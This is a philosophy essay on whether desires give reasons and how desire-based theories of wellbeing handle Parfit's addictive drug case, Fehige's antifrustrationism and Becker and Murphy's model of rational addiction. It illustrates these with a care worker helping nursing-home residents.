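A fact R is a reason for a person X to do A if and only if X desires some outcome p, and R helps explain why X would promote p by doing A.

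Here X is Ronnie, A is going to the party, p is his dancing, and R is the fact that there will be dancing there. By "promotes", Schroeder means "makes more likely than it already is". Ronnie's desire to dance is part of the definition, but it isn't R, the reason. Schroeder still holds that every reason fits this definition, so every reason depends on a desire.

Scanlon accepts in *Précis of what we owe to each other* that some reasons depend on what a person is like. But he denies that all of them do. Most of us think that a man has a reason to be decent to his wife even if he has no desire to be. Schroeder sees the difficulty for his own theory. If all reasons depend on what people want, it is hard to see how everyone could have a reason not to do wrong. J. L. Mackie concluded that nothing is really wrong. Gilbert Harman concluded that wrongness is relative to people who have the right reasons,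 and Philippa Foot concluded that an act can be wrong even if not everyone has a reason to avoid it.

Schroeder wants to avoid all three conclusions, so he requires very little for something to count as a reason. The Notre Dame reviewer observes that, on Schroeder's theory, people have a reason to eat their cars, because cars contain some nutrients and people want nutrients. Everyone has many desires, and almost any action makes some desired thing a little more likely, so the husband probably has a reason to be decent too.

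This reason would be little comfort to his wife if it were as weak as the reason to eat the car. But Schroeder also rejects Proportionalism, his name for the view that a reason's weight depends on how strong the desire behind it is and how well the action promotes that desire. A reason can therefore be weighty even when the desire behind it is faint, or trivial even when the desire is intense. Unlike most desire-based theorists, Schroeder can say that Quinn's radio man has a reason to turn on radios, but that it stays tiny however strong the urge becomes.

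The reviewer doubts that Schroeder can resist Proportionalism so easily. Suppose Ronnie already has a 50 per cent chance of dancing tonight. Phoning the organiser would raise it to 51 per cent, and taking a nap would lower it to 49 per cent. His desire to dance gives him a reason to phone but none to nap, so it gives him more reason to phone than to nap. Likewise, for any two actions, he has more reason to take the one with the better chance of dancing whenever his existing chance lies between the two. To resist Proportionalism, Schroeder would have to say that this ranking can change when the existing chance is lower than both, which would be odd.

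A more general worry is that desires play a very small role, since they make almost everything a reason and something else determines which reasons matter. The reviewer also doubts that treating desires as background conditions will satisfy anyone who thought they were the wrong place to look for reasons. Someone who finds it implausible that a husband should be decent because he wants something will find it no more plausible that his wife's feelings are a reason for him because he wants it. This seems right, and the distinction between reasons and their conditions leaves much undecided. Scanlon would say that the husband would still have his reason if he lost every desire that decency serves. Schroeder has to say that he would not, though he can add that in practice nobody lacks all such desires.

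Even so, their views have similar practical implications for Daniel. Neither of them thinks he can tell how strong Margaret's reasons are from how strong her desires are.

### When someone just feels like it

All this would be incomplete if a desire were sometimes a reason in its own right, and Chang thinks it often is. Sometimes, when she is walking, she just feels like turning a cartwheel. She isn't after exercise and doesn't judge that it would be good in any way.

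Chang's argument starts with Buridan's ass, the donkey of medieval legend that stands halfway between two identical bales of hay. Suppose that it just feels like eating the left one, and not because of anything about that bale, such as its being on the left. Chang thinks that the ass would then have most reason to go left. If it went right, we would be puzzled and look for some further reason to explain it.

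If the ass would enjoy the left bale more, Chang replies, the extra enjoyment could only consist in its feeling like having the left one, since the bales are the same. The ass might be distracted if it didn't get its choice, but it might also not mind and happily eat the right bale. Or it might go left for no reason, as people drum their fingers while they wait, but people usually do that without attending to it, whereas the ass is attending to the hay.

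A sceptic could allow that feeling like something can break a tie, as a coin toss does, when the real reasons don't settle a choice. Chang thinks it counts from the start. If someone feels like Chinese food, that counts in favour of a Chinese meal even if an Italian one is better in every other way. Chang thinks such feelings count in choices of food, places to live, careers and partners, and can decide some of them. Someone who would otherwise have most reason to become a doctor might have most reason to become a philosopher because she is drawn to philosophy. But these feelings don't always count, in Chang's view, and someone who can save either one drowning stranger or two should not consult her inclinations.

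This is close to Scanlon's example, but Scanlon thinks being drawn to philosophy lets its value count for a particular person, whereas Chang thinks it adds a reason to any that the value of philosophy already gives. In Chang's account, the desire is a favourer, because it is itself a reason for the choice, and its relevance to the choice is the enabler, because it lets the desire count as a reason.

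Chang calls the result a hybrid view: some reasons come from what is valuable and others from what a person wants. She assumes that the pure desire-based view is false and tries to show that the two can fit together. Suppose she is terrified of cockroaches. They are harmless, so there is nothing good about running away from one as such. But running away is also calming her fear, and under that description she has a reason to do it. Similarly, eating ice cream is also satisfying a desire for it. These are facts about what she is doing, so her reasons need not come from a special source inside her. The comparison is less helpful because fear is unpleasant. Even if it doesn't distract her from anything, calming it seems good for her in a way that getting the left bale is not good for a donkey that would happily eat either.

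Raz's charge of double counting depends on the claim that people desire things for reasons. Tanyi wants to defend that claim against Chang's cases. One defence is that actions like turning a cartwheel aren't intentional, so nobody does them for reasons. Tanyi rejects this. A kleptomaniac may be unable to control whether she steals, but Chang could easily have walked on without turning a cartwheel. A smoker who is trying to quit can also resist one last cigarette that she wants but thinks she shouldn't have.

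Another defence is that people respond to reasons they never notice. For example, we pull back from pain without thinking that it is a reason to pull back. Evolution plausibly equipped us to respond to pain, but it is much less plausible that it equipped anyone to respond to the greenness of spinach, which draws Chang to a dish in one of her examples. Tanyi concludes that this defence needs an account of our capacity to respond to unnoticed reasons, which nobody has given.

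Tanyi has more hope for an idea of Jennifer Hawkins's. Infants look surprised when an object seems to break the rules that objects follow, long before they have the concept of an object. Hawkins suggests that they also feel some of their responses to be fitting before they have the concept of a reason, and that adults still have such feelings. If so, when Chang feels like turning a cartwheel, turning one would feel right to her even if she doesn't judge that she has a reason to. Tanyi admits that developmental psychology has not yet produced evidence for this. Hawkins's idea would also show only that the cartwheel seems to Chang to be a good idea. Whether she has any reason to turn it would depend on whether the feeling was right, and such feelings can be wrong, as when a diabetic feels like eating cake that would kill him.

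Tanyi (2011), in *Desires as additional reasons?*, considers a different reply to the tie-breaking cases. People may have higher-order reasons to let small choices depend on what they feel like, such as saving time or leaving room for spontaneity. Scanlon's walk to the office fits this well. Tanyi thinks Chang underrates this reply, but that it answers her challenge only in part or, depending on how much weight one gives her cases, not at all. Chang objects that feeling drawn to something also matters in choosing a career, which is not a small choice. A value-based theorist can respond that disliking a career matters because one spends so long in it.

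Shaw (2020), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, makes a simpler objection. Even if it is rational for someone who is drawn to the pear to take it, and puzzling if she takes the banana, it doesn't follow that being drawn to the pear is a reason to take it. Suppose a man tells us that it is raining and that the match is off if it rains, but fails to conclude that the match is off. This would puzzle us too, and we would wonder whether he was tired. But his reason to believe that the match is off is the rain and the rule about rain, not his beliefs about them. His failure puzzles us because it suggests that his mind isn't working normally. Someone who wants the pear but takes the banana, without any other motive, might puzzle us for the same reason.

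This seems enough to block the inference from the puzzle to the reason. It removes much of the support Chang gets from Buridan's ass, though it doesn't show that her conclusion is false, and Shaw doesn't claim that it does. Chang's restaurant case is weaker on its own because it is hard to imagine feeling like Chinese food without expecting to enjoy it.

Shaw also doubts Smithies and Weiss's view that merely feeling attracted to something makes it rational to pursue it. A device in someone's brain might interfere with the system that normally produces her attractions, so that she becomes drawn to saucers of mud. The attraction may feel like any other, but it doesn't seem to make collecting mud any more sensible. By contrast, if damaged nerves cause pain in a healthy leg, the sufferer has as much reason to take a painkiller as anyone else with the same pain.

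Shaw proposes that attractions matter because of what they are for. Someone sees a friend enjoying a cold beer, feels drawn to having one, and buys it. If it disappoints them, they are less likely to want one next time. When this system works normally, it steers people towards things that are good for them, so they can sensibly follow their attractions. When it breaks down, they lose that justification. Smithies and Weiss could reply that the woman has a very weak reason to collect mud. But Shaw's proposal explains why it would be sensible to go along with most people's attractions and not with hers. It also lets a helper like Daniel check whether Margaret's wants still respond to how things turn out for her.

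### Whose wants count for how much

Even if Chang is right, a person's desire gives a reason to that person. Ronnie may have an excellent reason to go dancing, but that doesn't mean a stranger should pay for his taxi.

In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) discusses how to compare what different people stand to gain or lose from an action or policy. A subjective standard compares these gains and losses only by the preferences of the people affected. An objective standard brings in other considerations, such as how important food or health is in a human life. Scanlon argues that subjective standards give strongly counterintuitive answers about whose claims are urgent.

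Scanlon's best-known example is a man who would go without a decent diet in order to build a monument to his god. The man cares more about the monument than about eating well, but Scanlon denies that this makes his claim on strangers for help with the monument as strong as a claim for help in getting enough to eat, even if both would burden them equally. Scanlon allows that the man may have some claim to help with his project, but denies that its strength has to match the importance the man attaches to it.

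A subjective standard also makes it hard to treat people with modest wants fairly. Suppose Daniel has half an hour to spare. Margaret would happily miss lunch to have him polish her late husband's medals, while Arthur needs help to eat his lunch and doesn't much care about it today. It seems clear that Daniel should help Arthur, but if he went by strength of preference, he would polish the medals.

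People who distrust officials dislike this way of ranking wants. In *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, Bruenig (2013) quotes the monument passage in a dispute about whether governments should give poor people cash or goods such as food, and calls the argument "very wrong". One objection is that a helper who ranks a man's diet above his monument overrides his judgement about his own life. The man knows what hunger is like and has decided that the monument matters more. If he is a sane adult, it is hard to see why a stranger's view should prevail.

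The objection is strong when the example is used to settle what form help should take, but weak when it is used to settle how much help is owed. Scanlon's claim is about how much strangers owe the man, and it doesn't follow that they must give it as food. They could set the amount by how badly he needs to eat, give him that much in cash, and let him spend it on stone. This respects his judgement about his own life without letting him increase his share by wanting something expensive very badly. Similarly, if Daniel owes Margaret half an hour of his time, she should have a large say in whether he spends it on her lunch or on the medals, though she has much less say over Arthur's half-hour.

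This compromise leaves some difficulties. If the man spends his food money on stone, his hunger will be just as urgent next week. If strangers keep feeding him, they will end up paying for the monument, but if they stop, they will be letting him go hungry because they disapprove of how he spends money. Scanlon also admits that the grounds for using objective standards seem inconclusive and possibly circular. It would be circular, for example, to say that food is more urgent than a monument because people have a stronger claim to it, and that they have a stronger claim to it because it is more urgent. Still, few people who reject objective standards in argument would be content for Daniel to polish medals while Arthur went without lunch.

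### Ordering dessert for an absent friend

Nadia and Omar are having dinner. Omar goes outside to take a phone call and asks Nadia to order him the lemon tart before the kitchen closes. She seems to have several reasons to do it. He will enjoy it, he will be disappointed without it, and he asked her to. He has also eaten here before, so his choice suggests that the tart is good.

Suppose Omar has a heavy cold and won't be able to taste or enjoy the tart. He has been looking forward to it all day, so Nadia can still spare him a disappointment. Now suppose he never minds about food for long and will have forgotten the tart by the time he sits down. He still chose it over everything else on the menu, so perhaps it has some appeal that Nadia doesn't know about. His grandmother may have made one like it. Nadia messages him to ask, and he replies that there is nothing special about the tart and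 he just feels like it.

Nadia should still order the tart, because Omar asked her to and she agreed. She would have the same sort of reason if he had asked her to post a letter. But his desire still matters, because the request counts only if he still wants the tart. If the waiter has just heard Omar say on the phone that he couldn't eat another thing, Omar's request no longer gives her much reason to order it.

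Finally, suppose that he never asked. Nadia knows only that he feels like the tart and that he won't taste it if it comes or miss it if it doesn't. It is hard to see why she should pay for one. Chang could say that Omar has a reason to have it, but Nadia would need some further reason to act on his behalf. On Schroeder's theory, her reasons depend on what she wants. If she wants Omar to get whatever he wants, the fact that he wants the tart explains why ordering it would promote her desire, so his desire becomes a reason for her. Schroeder allows for such cases but regards them as unusual, though they are typical for a helper whose goal is to satisfy someone else's desires. But that goal is what makes the other person's desire a reason for her, so she can't cite that reason to show that the goal is a good one.

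If dessert is included in the price and Nadia has to pick the tart or the mousse for Omar, most people in her place would pick the tart. Chang would say that Omar's feeling like the tart is a reason to pick it. Shaw's explanation also works, since ordering the mousse would suggest that Nadia hadn't been paying attention to her friend. On either explanation, Omar would be no worse off with the mousse.

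Nadia can also have a reason to order the tart when Omar doesn't want it. Suppose his cold has gone and he says he isn't in the mood for anything sweet. If he says this every time and then eats half of hers with obvious delight, she has good reason to order two.

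## Parfit's addictive drug and theories of wellbeing based on desire

When Omar wants a lemon tart, Nadia can satisfy his desire by ordering one. On the summative theory, which adds up satisfied desires and subtracts frustrated ones, she could also make his life go better by giving him a strong new desire and satisfying it every day. Parfit tests whether that is plausible with the case of an addictive drug.

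### The case and the sum

Parfit addresses a reader, here called Leo, who accepts the summative theory. Parfit says he is about to improve Leo's life by injecting him with an addictive drug. From then on, Leo will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire, the injection and its after-effects will be neither pleasant nor painful in themselves. The desire would become very painful if Leo went without the drug for an hour, but he will have ample supplies and can inject himself as soon as he wakes. He will spend the rest of each day as he does now.

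Leo still wishes he could be cured of his addiction, but this wish is fairly weak. He dislikes the thought of being addicted to anything, and having to carry the drug around is a minor nuisance.

Parfit gives no figures. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the morning desire has a strength of 10 and the wish not to be addicted has a strength of 2, and that both count once a day. Over a year, the total is

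365 × 10 − 365 × 2 = 3,650 − 730 = +2,920.

If Leo had never heard of the drug, he would have neither desire and the total would be 0. So the summative theory implies that the addiction benefits him. The total with addiction is positive whenever the craving is stronger than the wish, so this result doesn't depend on the exact figures. If Leo stayed free of the drug but kept wanting not to be addicted, that satisfied wish would add 730 a year, which is still well below the total with addiction.

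Parfit finds this implausible. Even someone who thinks that many things besides pleasure matter can doubt that Leo gains anything from an endless series of cravings and injections. Parfit adds that there are countless real cases like this, in which one of two ways of living would satisfy more of a person's day-to-day desires, but she would prefer the other on the whole, whichever she lived.

One might try to avoid the result by judging both futures by what Leo wants now. He has no craving yet, only the wish not to be addicted, so the addicted life scores −730. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, explains why relying on a person's actual desires is a mistake. If Leo refuses the drug, his actual desires imply that addiction would have been worse for him. If he accepts it, his actual desires include the craving, and those desires imply that addiction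 is better for him than the life he gave up. The approach also gets ordinary cases wrong. Someone may prefer his usual food, which barely excites him, and have no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine. If he would love the new food once he tried it, it would surely be better for him.

Parfit and Heathwood therefore judge each possible life by the desires the person would have in it. Heathwood tests this with another case. A billionaire offers to move someone to a city she doesn't like, with friends she doesn't want and a career that bores her, and to give her a pill that will gradually make her want all of it. She would then get far more of what she wants than she does now. Heathwood concludes that the new life would be better for her, but he wouldn't accept such an offer himself, and he doesn't think refusing it would be irrational. Leo might likewise have good reason to refuse a drug that would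 benefit him. That would explain his refusal, but not why the drug seems to do him no good.

### Ignoring desires a person would rather not have

Leo would rather not have his craving, so perhaps it shouldn't count. If we ignore every desire that a person would prefer not to have, the 3,650 disappears and a year of addiction scores −730, which looks right.

Parfit rejects this second-order veto because it implies that great pain can't be bad for the person in it. Someone in great pain has a very strong desire not to be in that state. She would also prefer not to have this desire, because if she didn't mind the state, it wouldn't be painful. So under the veto, her desire for the pain to stop doesn't count towards her wellbeing. If that desire has a strength of 10, a year of daily pain contributes 0 to her wellbeing instead of −3,650.

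A defender could narrow the veto so that it removes a desire only if the person would rather not have it even if it were always satisfied. Leo always gets his injection and would still rather not crave it, so his craving doesn't count. But someone whose desire to be free of pain is always satisfied is never in pain, and has little reason to mind having the desire. Her desire can therefore still count under the narrower veto, which means pain can again be bad for her.

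This answers Parfit's objection, but the narrower veto still removes too much. Heathwood describes someone whose severe religious upbringing left her with a preference against some innocent pleasures she regularly enjoys. Suppose she loves to dance on Saturdays and wishes she didn't. The narrower veto implies that dancing doesn't benefit her, however much she loves it. It seems much more plausible that she benefits from the dancing and would benefit even more if she stopped disapproving of it.

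### Counting only global desires

Parfit preferred to count only global desires, which are about someone's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Leo's wish not to be an addict is global, but his desire for this morning's injection is not. Parfit thinks we can ignore the morning desires because Leo already considered them when he formed his global preference. The total is again −730.

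Parfit has another argument for counting only global desires. Suppose he could have either fifty wonderful years, full of love and achievement, or an indefinitely long life in which each day is only just worth living and contains a few small pleasures. If we add up satisfied desires, the drab life is better if it lasts long enough. Parfit doesn't believe this, and he would globally prefer the fifty years.

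Heathwood replies by comparing the fifty years with a life that lasts twice as long and is about 95 per cent as good in each year. The longer life seems better. The same is true of a life twice as long again, with another small drop in quality. After 90 such steps, each year is only about 1 per cent as good as a year of the original life, yet every step seemed an improvement. If each life is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first. The argument doesn't make this drab life attractive, but anyone who rejects that life has to find fault with one of the steps, and it is hard to say which.

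It is also unclear which desires are global. Heathwood points out that when Leo wants an injection, the injection is a part of his life that he can consider as a whole. If this makes the craving global, the total goes back to +2,920. But Parfit's own youthful hope of becoming a philosopher wasn't about his whole life. If "global" means that no higher-order desire conflicts with the desire, the theory is again close to the veto and its problem with pain.

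Another of Heathwood's cases causes difficulty even if we let Parfit decide which desires are global. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. A man can divert it onto a side track, but he is on that track himself. He reflects that each of the five matters just as much as he does, grits his teeth and pulls the lever. He gets the outcome he most wanted, but it is plainly not the best one for him.

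The summative theory can explain why dying was bad for him, because he loses the chance to satisfy all the desires he would have satisfied in the rest of his life. The global theory seems to imply that dying was best for him, because he preferred the life that ended there. Heathwood compares the drug and the trolley to Scylla and Charybdis, because adding up all of a person's desires gives the wrong answer about the drug, and relying on his overall preference gives the wrong answer about the trolley.

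The best reply is that the man's preference isn't about his own life. He wants the five to live, and if they were safe he would much rather live too. Parfit would count only desires about one's own life, so he would exclude this preference. Heathwood thinks this restriction excludes too much, because a fan can benefit when her team wins, even though her desire is about the team. The reply also fails if the man wants his life to be one in which he never saves himself at the expense of five others. That desire is about his life as a whole, and pulling the lever would fulfil it. A global theorist could accept that a heroic death is best for someone with this desire, but would then struggle to explain what he sacrificed.

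A further problem is that a helper might satisfy someone's global desires by changing the desires instead of her life. *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that the global theory is really the view that a person's life goes well if she judges that it does. If so, she could make her life excellent just by deciding that it was. Parfit's example of a parent in exile partly answers this objection. The parent badly wanted to bring up his children well and never learns that his mistakes have ruined their lives, so his desire is frustrated however highly he rates his life. But people can also change what they want. If someone persuaded Leo to be proud of his addiction, his wish of strength 2 not to be addicted might become an equally strong wish to remain so. His yearly total would then go from −730 to +730, although his mornings would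 be the same.

L. W. Sumner, who defends a life-satisfaction theory, requires that a person's endorsement of her life be informed and not produced by manipulation. This would rule out planting the new wish by trickery, but it would still allow someone to decide freely, with all the facts, that her life is perfect because two is a prime number.

The same working paper argues that on a global theory, nothing can be good or bad for creatures that can't think about their lives as a whole, so setting fire to a dog would not make it worse off. If we adopt a different theory for animals, perhaps that their wellbeing consists in pleasure, then at some point in human evolution a parent's wellbeing consisted in pleasure and their child's in something else, although their minds were almost the same. Similarly, if a nursing home resident with advanced dementia can no longer think about her life as a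 whole, Daniel could still consult the global desires she had when she was well, but the theory wouldn't tell him why a warm bath is good for her this evening.

### Counting informed desires

More information doesn't help Leo much, because Parfit told him about the drug in advance. His craving doesn't rest on a false belief, so it could easily persist through any amount of vivid reflection on the facts, and the total would stay at +2,920. Information seems more likely to weaken his wish not to be addicted. If he dislikes the idea of addiction because he associates it with illness and debt, he might stop minding when he takes in that this drug causes neither. The total would then rise to +3,650.

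An informed-desire theorist could instead ask which life Leo would prefer overall if he knew exactly what each was like. Parfit supposes that Leo would prefer not to be addicted, so this gives the answer Parfit wants. But it still relies on Leo's overall preference, so it has the same problem in the trolley case, where the man who pulls the lever needn't be mistaken about anything.

Parfit also doubts that informed preferences always match what is good for a person. He borrows John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass on different lawns. The man knows he could make great progress in a useful branch of applied mathematics, but he still prefers counting grass. Someone else, fully informed, might prefer a life of secretly causing as much pain as possible. The informed theory implies that these lives could be best for the people who want them.

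A defender could say that no informed person would want such a life, but Parfit thinks this reply is inadequate. If we agree that the life would be bad for someone who did want it, we have admitted that something other than his informed preference determines what is good for him. Sidgwick held instead that a person's ultimate good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. This might exclude Leo's craving, but only if we add an account of which desires are reasonable.

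### Counting only what appeals to a person

Heathwood thinks the trouble comes from an ambiguity in the word "desire", which he illustrates with an example from Justin Gosling. Gosling is longing to go for a walk when a note arrives from a depressed friend who relies on his company. He visits the friend, with a sinking heart. He chose to visit, so in one sense he must have wanted to. But the visit didn't appeal to him at all, and the walk did. In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to pursue, and their choices settle which desires are strongest. In the genuine-attraction sense, they want what appeals to them, and the more something appeals, the stronger the desire. Heathwood counts only genuine attractions towards wellbeing.

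Parfit doesn't say whether the injections appeal to Leo. Heathwood interprets the case as one where they don't, which makes Leo like Quinn's radio man. On that reading, the 3,650 becomes 0. The total is then −730 if being an addict repels Leo and 0 if he merely disapproves of it, so the drug doesn't benefit him in either case.

The theory also explains why the man who pulls the lever in the trolley case makes a sacrifice. Heathwood still adds up desires over a lifetime, so the man loses everything that would have appealed to him later. The same goes for smaller sacrifices. If two friends both crave the last slice of pizza, and one claims to be full so that the other can have it, she has done what she most wanted in the behavioural sense. But if only eating the slice herself appealed to her, she has still given something up.

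One objection to Heathwood is that a perfectly cool, rational being could aim to win a game of chess without finding the prospect attractive, and would surely be better off if it won. Heathwood suspects that people who think so are imagining someone like Spock from *Star Trek*, who does care about things, despite appearances. A being with only behavioural desires would take no pleasure in winning and wouldn't mind losing. Heathwood compares such a being to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and denies that winning would do it any good. This seems right about a being to whom nothing matters. It is less obvious that success does no good to a person who has worked for something dutifully, but without enthusiasm, for years.

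If Leo finds the injections appealing, his total on Heathwood's theory is again +2,920, and Heathwood accepts that the drug benefits Leo. Real addictions bring rising doses, illness and neglected responsibilities, but Parfit's example leaves all of these out. His case is more like introducing someone to a new food or hobby that he comes to love. The word "addiction" may make us assume that something bad must be happening.

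Heathwood goes further and suspects that Parfit's case is impossible. Leo strongly wants the injection and still wants it while he knows it is happening, but supposedly gets no pleasure from it. This conflicts with Parfit's own view that pleasant experiences are those we want while having them. The argument seems to work if Leo's attraction lasts through the injection. But he might long for the drug until the needle goes in and then feel nothing. Since Heathwood also counts desires about the future, his theory seems to imply that Leo benefits every time this happens. Heathwood can say that getting what one longs for is good even when it disappoints, as desire theorists have to say in many other cases. But this is harder to believe when Leo is disappointed in the same way every morning for years.

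*The Desire Machine*, by Forrester, imagines a device that changes a person's desires until they perfectly match how the world already is. The person then has everything she wants and no motivation to do anything. Her life doesn't seem to have improved, even if everything around her now appeals to her. Forrester concludes that the value of satisfying a desire depends on how fitting it is to want the thing. If it isn't fitting to want the injection, Leo's 3,650 becomes 0, however much the drug appeals to him. This is plausible, but it partly abandons the idea that people's own desires determine what is good for them. Someone also has to decide which desires are fitting, and a helper might simply favour his own tastes.

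### When a new satisfied desire adds nothing

The German philosopher Christoph Fehige counts Leo's cravings but denies that satisfying them is a gain. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, he wrote in 1998 that "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." On his view, which he calls antifrustrationism, having a satisfied desire is exactly as good as not having the desire, and only frustrated desires make things worse. Leo's satisfied cravings contribute 0 and his frustrated wish contributes −730, so he is better off without the drug.

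Fehige still gives helpers a reason to satisfy the desires people already have. If Margaret's desire to go to the wedding has a strength of 8, getting her there moves her from −8 to 0. But creating a new desire in her and satisfying it leaves her score unchanged. On the summative theory, a helper can override what Leo wants and then make up for it by giving him enough new desires and satisfying them. Fehige's view rules this out, which makes it attractive to anyone who worries about manipulation.

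Fehige's view depends on frustrated desires being bad for people. Heathwood (2022) defends that claim in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* against the alternative that getting something you are averse to is what is bad for you. The dispute makes no difference in Leo's case if he is averse to being addicted, because he both gets what he is averse to and has his desire to avoid it frustrated.

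Fehige's view is harder to accept when it comes to new interests. Suppose a contented woman hears a string quartet for the first time and loves music for the rest of her life. Fehige has to say that the love of music itself doesn't make her better off. He could reply that new interests often satisfy desires people already had, such as a desire for something to do in the evenings. This probably explains many cases, but if she really was content before, it is hard to believe she has gained nothing.

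Fehige's theory has more troubling implications for creating people. Imagine a child who would have a long, happy life with 30,000 satisfied desires of strength 10 and one frustrated desire of strength 1, perhaps because of a dull afternoon. Her life scores +299,999 on the summative theory but −1 on Fehige's, where not having the child scores 0. So, as far as her own desires are concerned, it would be better if she never existed. Even a life with no frustrated desires would be no better than no life. By the same reasoning, a planet of billions of happy people, each with one small disappointment, is worse than an empty one. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several philosophers who have criticised the view, and considers the objections of Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg, Sven Danielsson and Nils Holtug the most interesting.

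*Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* supports something close to Fehige's position. It argues that suffering is bad, but the absence of pleasure isn't a problem if nobody exists to miss it. On some theories of wellbeing, untroubled contentment is at least as good as intense pleasure. This helps explain why nobody has a complaint about not being born, but not why one dull afternoon should outweigh a lifetime of joy. *Against Conditional Beneficence* objects to a similarly negative account by the philosopher Johann Frick. It argues that if we can have a reason, for a possible person's own sake, not to create her when her life would be miserable, there seems to be no principled reason to deny that we can have a reason to create her when her life would be happy.

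A theorist could apply Fehige's rule only to new desires in people who already exist. That would handle Leo's case without implying anything about births. But the woman who discovers music would still be a problem, and the theorist would have to explain why satisfying a new desire is worth something to a new person but nothing to an existing one.

### Starting the addiction and supplying the drug

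Suppose Leo is already addicted and someone has to decide whether to give him today's dose. If he doesn't get it within an hour, he will be in severe pain. His wish for that pain to stop also counts, with a strength of, say, 20. On a morning without the drug, the summative theory gives −10 for the craving, −20 for the pain and −2 for the addiction, a total of −32. With the drug, it gives +10 for the satisfied craving and −2 for the addiction, a total of +8.

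The table shows how a year on the drug and a single morning with and without it score under each view. The scores are based on the assumptions that information would not change Leo's desires, that the injections don't appeal to him, and that he is genuinely averse both to being an addict and to the pain.

| What counts | A year on the drug | A morning with it | A morning without it |
|---|---|---|---|
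| All desires | +2,920 | +8 | −32 |
| Only desires Leo doesn't mind having | −730 | −2 | −2 |
| Only global desires | −730 | −2 | −2 |
| Informed desires | +2,920 | +8 | −32 |
| Only genuine attractions and aversions | −730 | −2 | −22 |
| Only frustrated desires | −730 | −2 | −32 |

It seems clear that nobody should start the addiction for Leo's benefit, but that someone who finds him addicted has a good reason to supply the drug. Only Heathwood's theory and Fehige's imply both. If all desires count, or all informed ones, starting the addiction is good for Leo. The original veto and the global theory correctly imply that nobody should start it, but they also imply that a morning with the drug is no better for him than a morning of agony without it. The narrower veto does better because it counts the pain. A global theorist could add that Leo has a global desire for a life without such mornings,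 but would then have to explain how much a single morning affects whether that desire is satisfied.

The reason to supply the drug doesn't count in favour of starting the addiction. Whoever injects Leo has a strong reason to keep supplying him afterwards, because he will suffer without the drug. But Leo wouldn't have faced that suffering without the first injection, so preventing it can't be a benefit of the injection.

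Supplying the drug may not be the best help, either. Suppose a week without it would end the craving for good. On Fehige's view, Leo loses 7 × 32 = 224 during that week but would lose 2 a day by staying on the drug, so he is better off for stopping after 112 days. On Heathwood's theory, he loses 154 during the week and is better off after 77 days. If all desires count, stopping never leaves him better off, because he gives up 8 a day for the rest of his life.

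Margaret had been smoking for a long time when Daniel met her. If a morning without tobacco makes her miserable, he has a reason to help her get some, or to help her through withdrawal if she decides to quit. He has no such reason to offer a first cigarette to a resident who has never smoked, even if he could promise that she would never run out.

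## Smokers and phone users, and what their choices show about what they want

Parfit could stipulate what his imagined addict wanted, but a helper usually has to infer what people want from what they do. Margaret has smoked about twenty cigarettes a day for sixty years. If choices show what people prefer, as many economists have assumed, there is very strong evidence that she prefers to smoke. But suppose she has also paid for two courses of hypnosis and once threw a full carton off a ferry. On the same assumption, those choices are evidence that she prefers to quit.

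### Addiction as a plan

Becker and Murphy (1988) claim in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* that even strong addictions are usually rational. They mean that the addict has stable preferences, foresees how her consumption will affect her, and follows a consistent plan to maximize her utility over her life.

In their model, a person's utility at any time depends on how much of the addictive good she consumes (c), on what else she buys, and on a stock (S) that her past consumption has built up. Leaving out any money she spends on running the stock down, it changes at the rate

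dS/dt = c − δS

where δ is the speed at which the effects of past consumption wear off. If the good is harmful, a larger stock lowers her later utility and earnings. So a rational smoker treats each cigarette as costing its price in the shop plus the money value of the harm it will do her later, and she smokes it only if it is worth both.

A person is potentially addicted, on their definition, if consuming more now leads her to consume more later. Past smoking has two opposing effects on a rational smoker. It makes another cigarette more worth having, but it also makes the further harm from another cigarette greater. Near a steady level of smoking, the first effect is larger when

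(σ + 2δ) × A > H

where σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, A is how much the stock adds to the value of one more cigarette, and H is how quickly additions to the stock become more damaging. Suppose δ is 0.2, A is 2 and H is 1. For a patient person with a discount rate of 0.05, the left side is 0.9, so she will not get hooked. For someone with a discount rate of 0.2 it is 1.2, so she may, although the cigarettes affect both of them in the same way.

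The model explains several familiar facts about addiction. When the first effect is strong enough, people who smoke less than a threshold amount drift towards abstaining, while those above it smoke more and more. This would explain why so few people smoke just a little. A divorce or the loss of a job can start an addiction that continues after the person's circumstances improve. The model also implies that people end strong addictions abruptly, so even throwing the carton into the sea might have been part of a plan.

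If Becker and Murphy are right, Margaret's smoking is good evidence of what she prefers, all things considered. *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, by the economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi, explains that under this theory a government should regulate addictive goods only because of the harm that users do to others. But Becker and Murphy acknowledge that they use a weak concept of rationality. They allow any discount rate, so a person who ignores the future still counts as rational. At 18, Margaret may have given no weight to what her lungs would be like at 78, so her plan could have been consistent and still be terrible for the woman Daniel is looking after.

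Economists have tested the theory of rational addiction by checking whether smokers respond to future prices. Someone who knows that cigarettes will soon cost more has a reason to cut down now, because smoking now will make her want more later. Gruber and Köszegi showed that earlier evidence of this response was very fragile. In their own test, they looked at American states where a tax increase had passed but not yet taken effect, and found that smoking fell in the meantime. In a 2004 paper on milk addiction, Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst showed that the older method, when applied to aggregate data, tends to produce evidence of addiction where there is none.

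So smokers do seem to look ahead. But a smoker who expects to be weak-willed next year also has a reason to cut down before the price rises, so the tax evidence doesn't show that smokers are carrying out a plan they endorse. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly than older and better educated ones. The model can account for this by assigning the first group higher discount rates, but then we learn little from it about whether smoking serves them well.

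The philosopher Jon Elster objects that the theory does not fit the many addicts who are ambivalent and wish they had more self-control. Margaret bought another carton the day after the ferry trip. A person carrying out her own plan does not need to put her cigarettes out of reach.

### Wanting more without liking more

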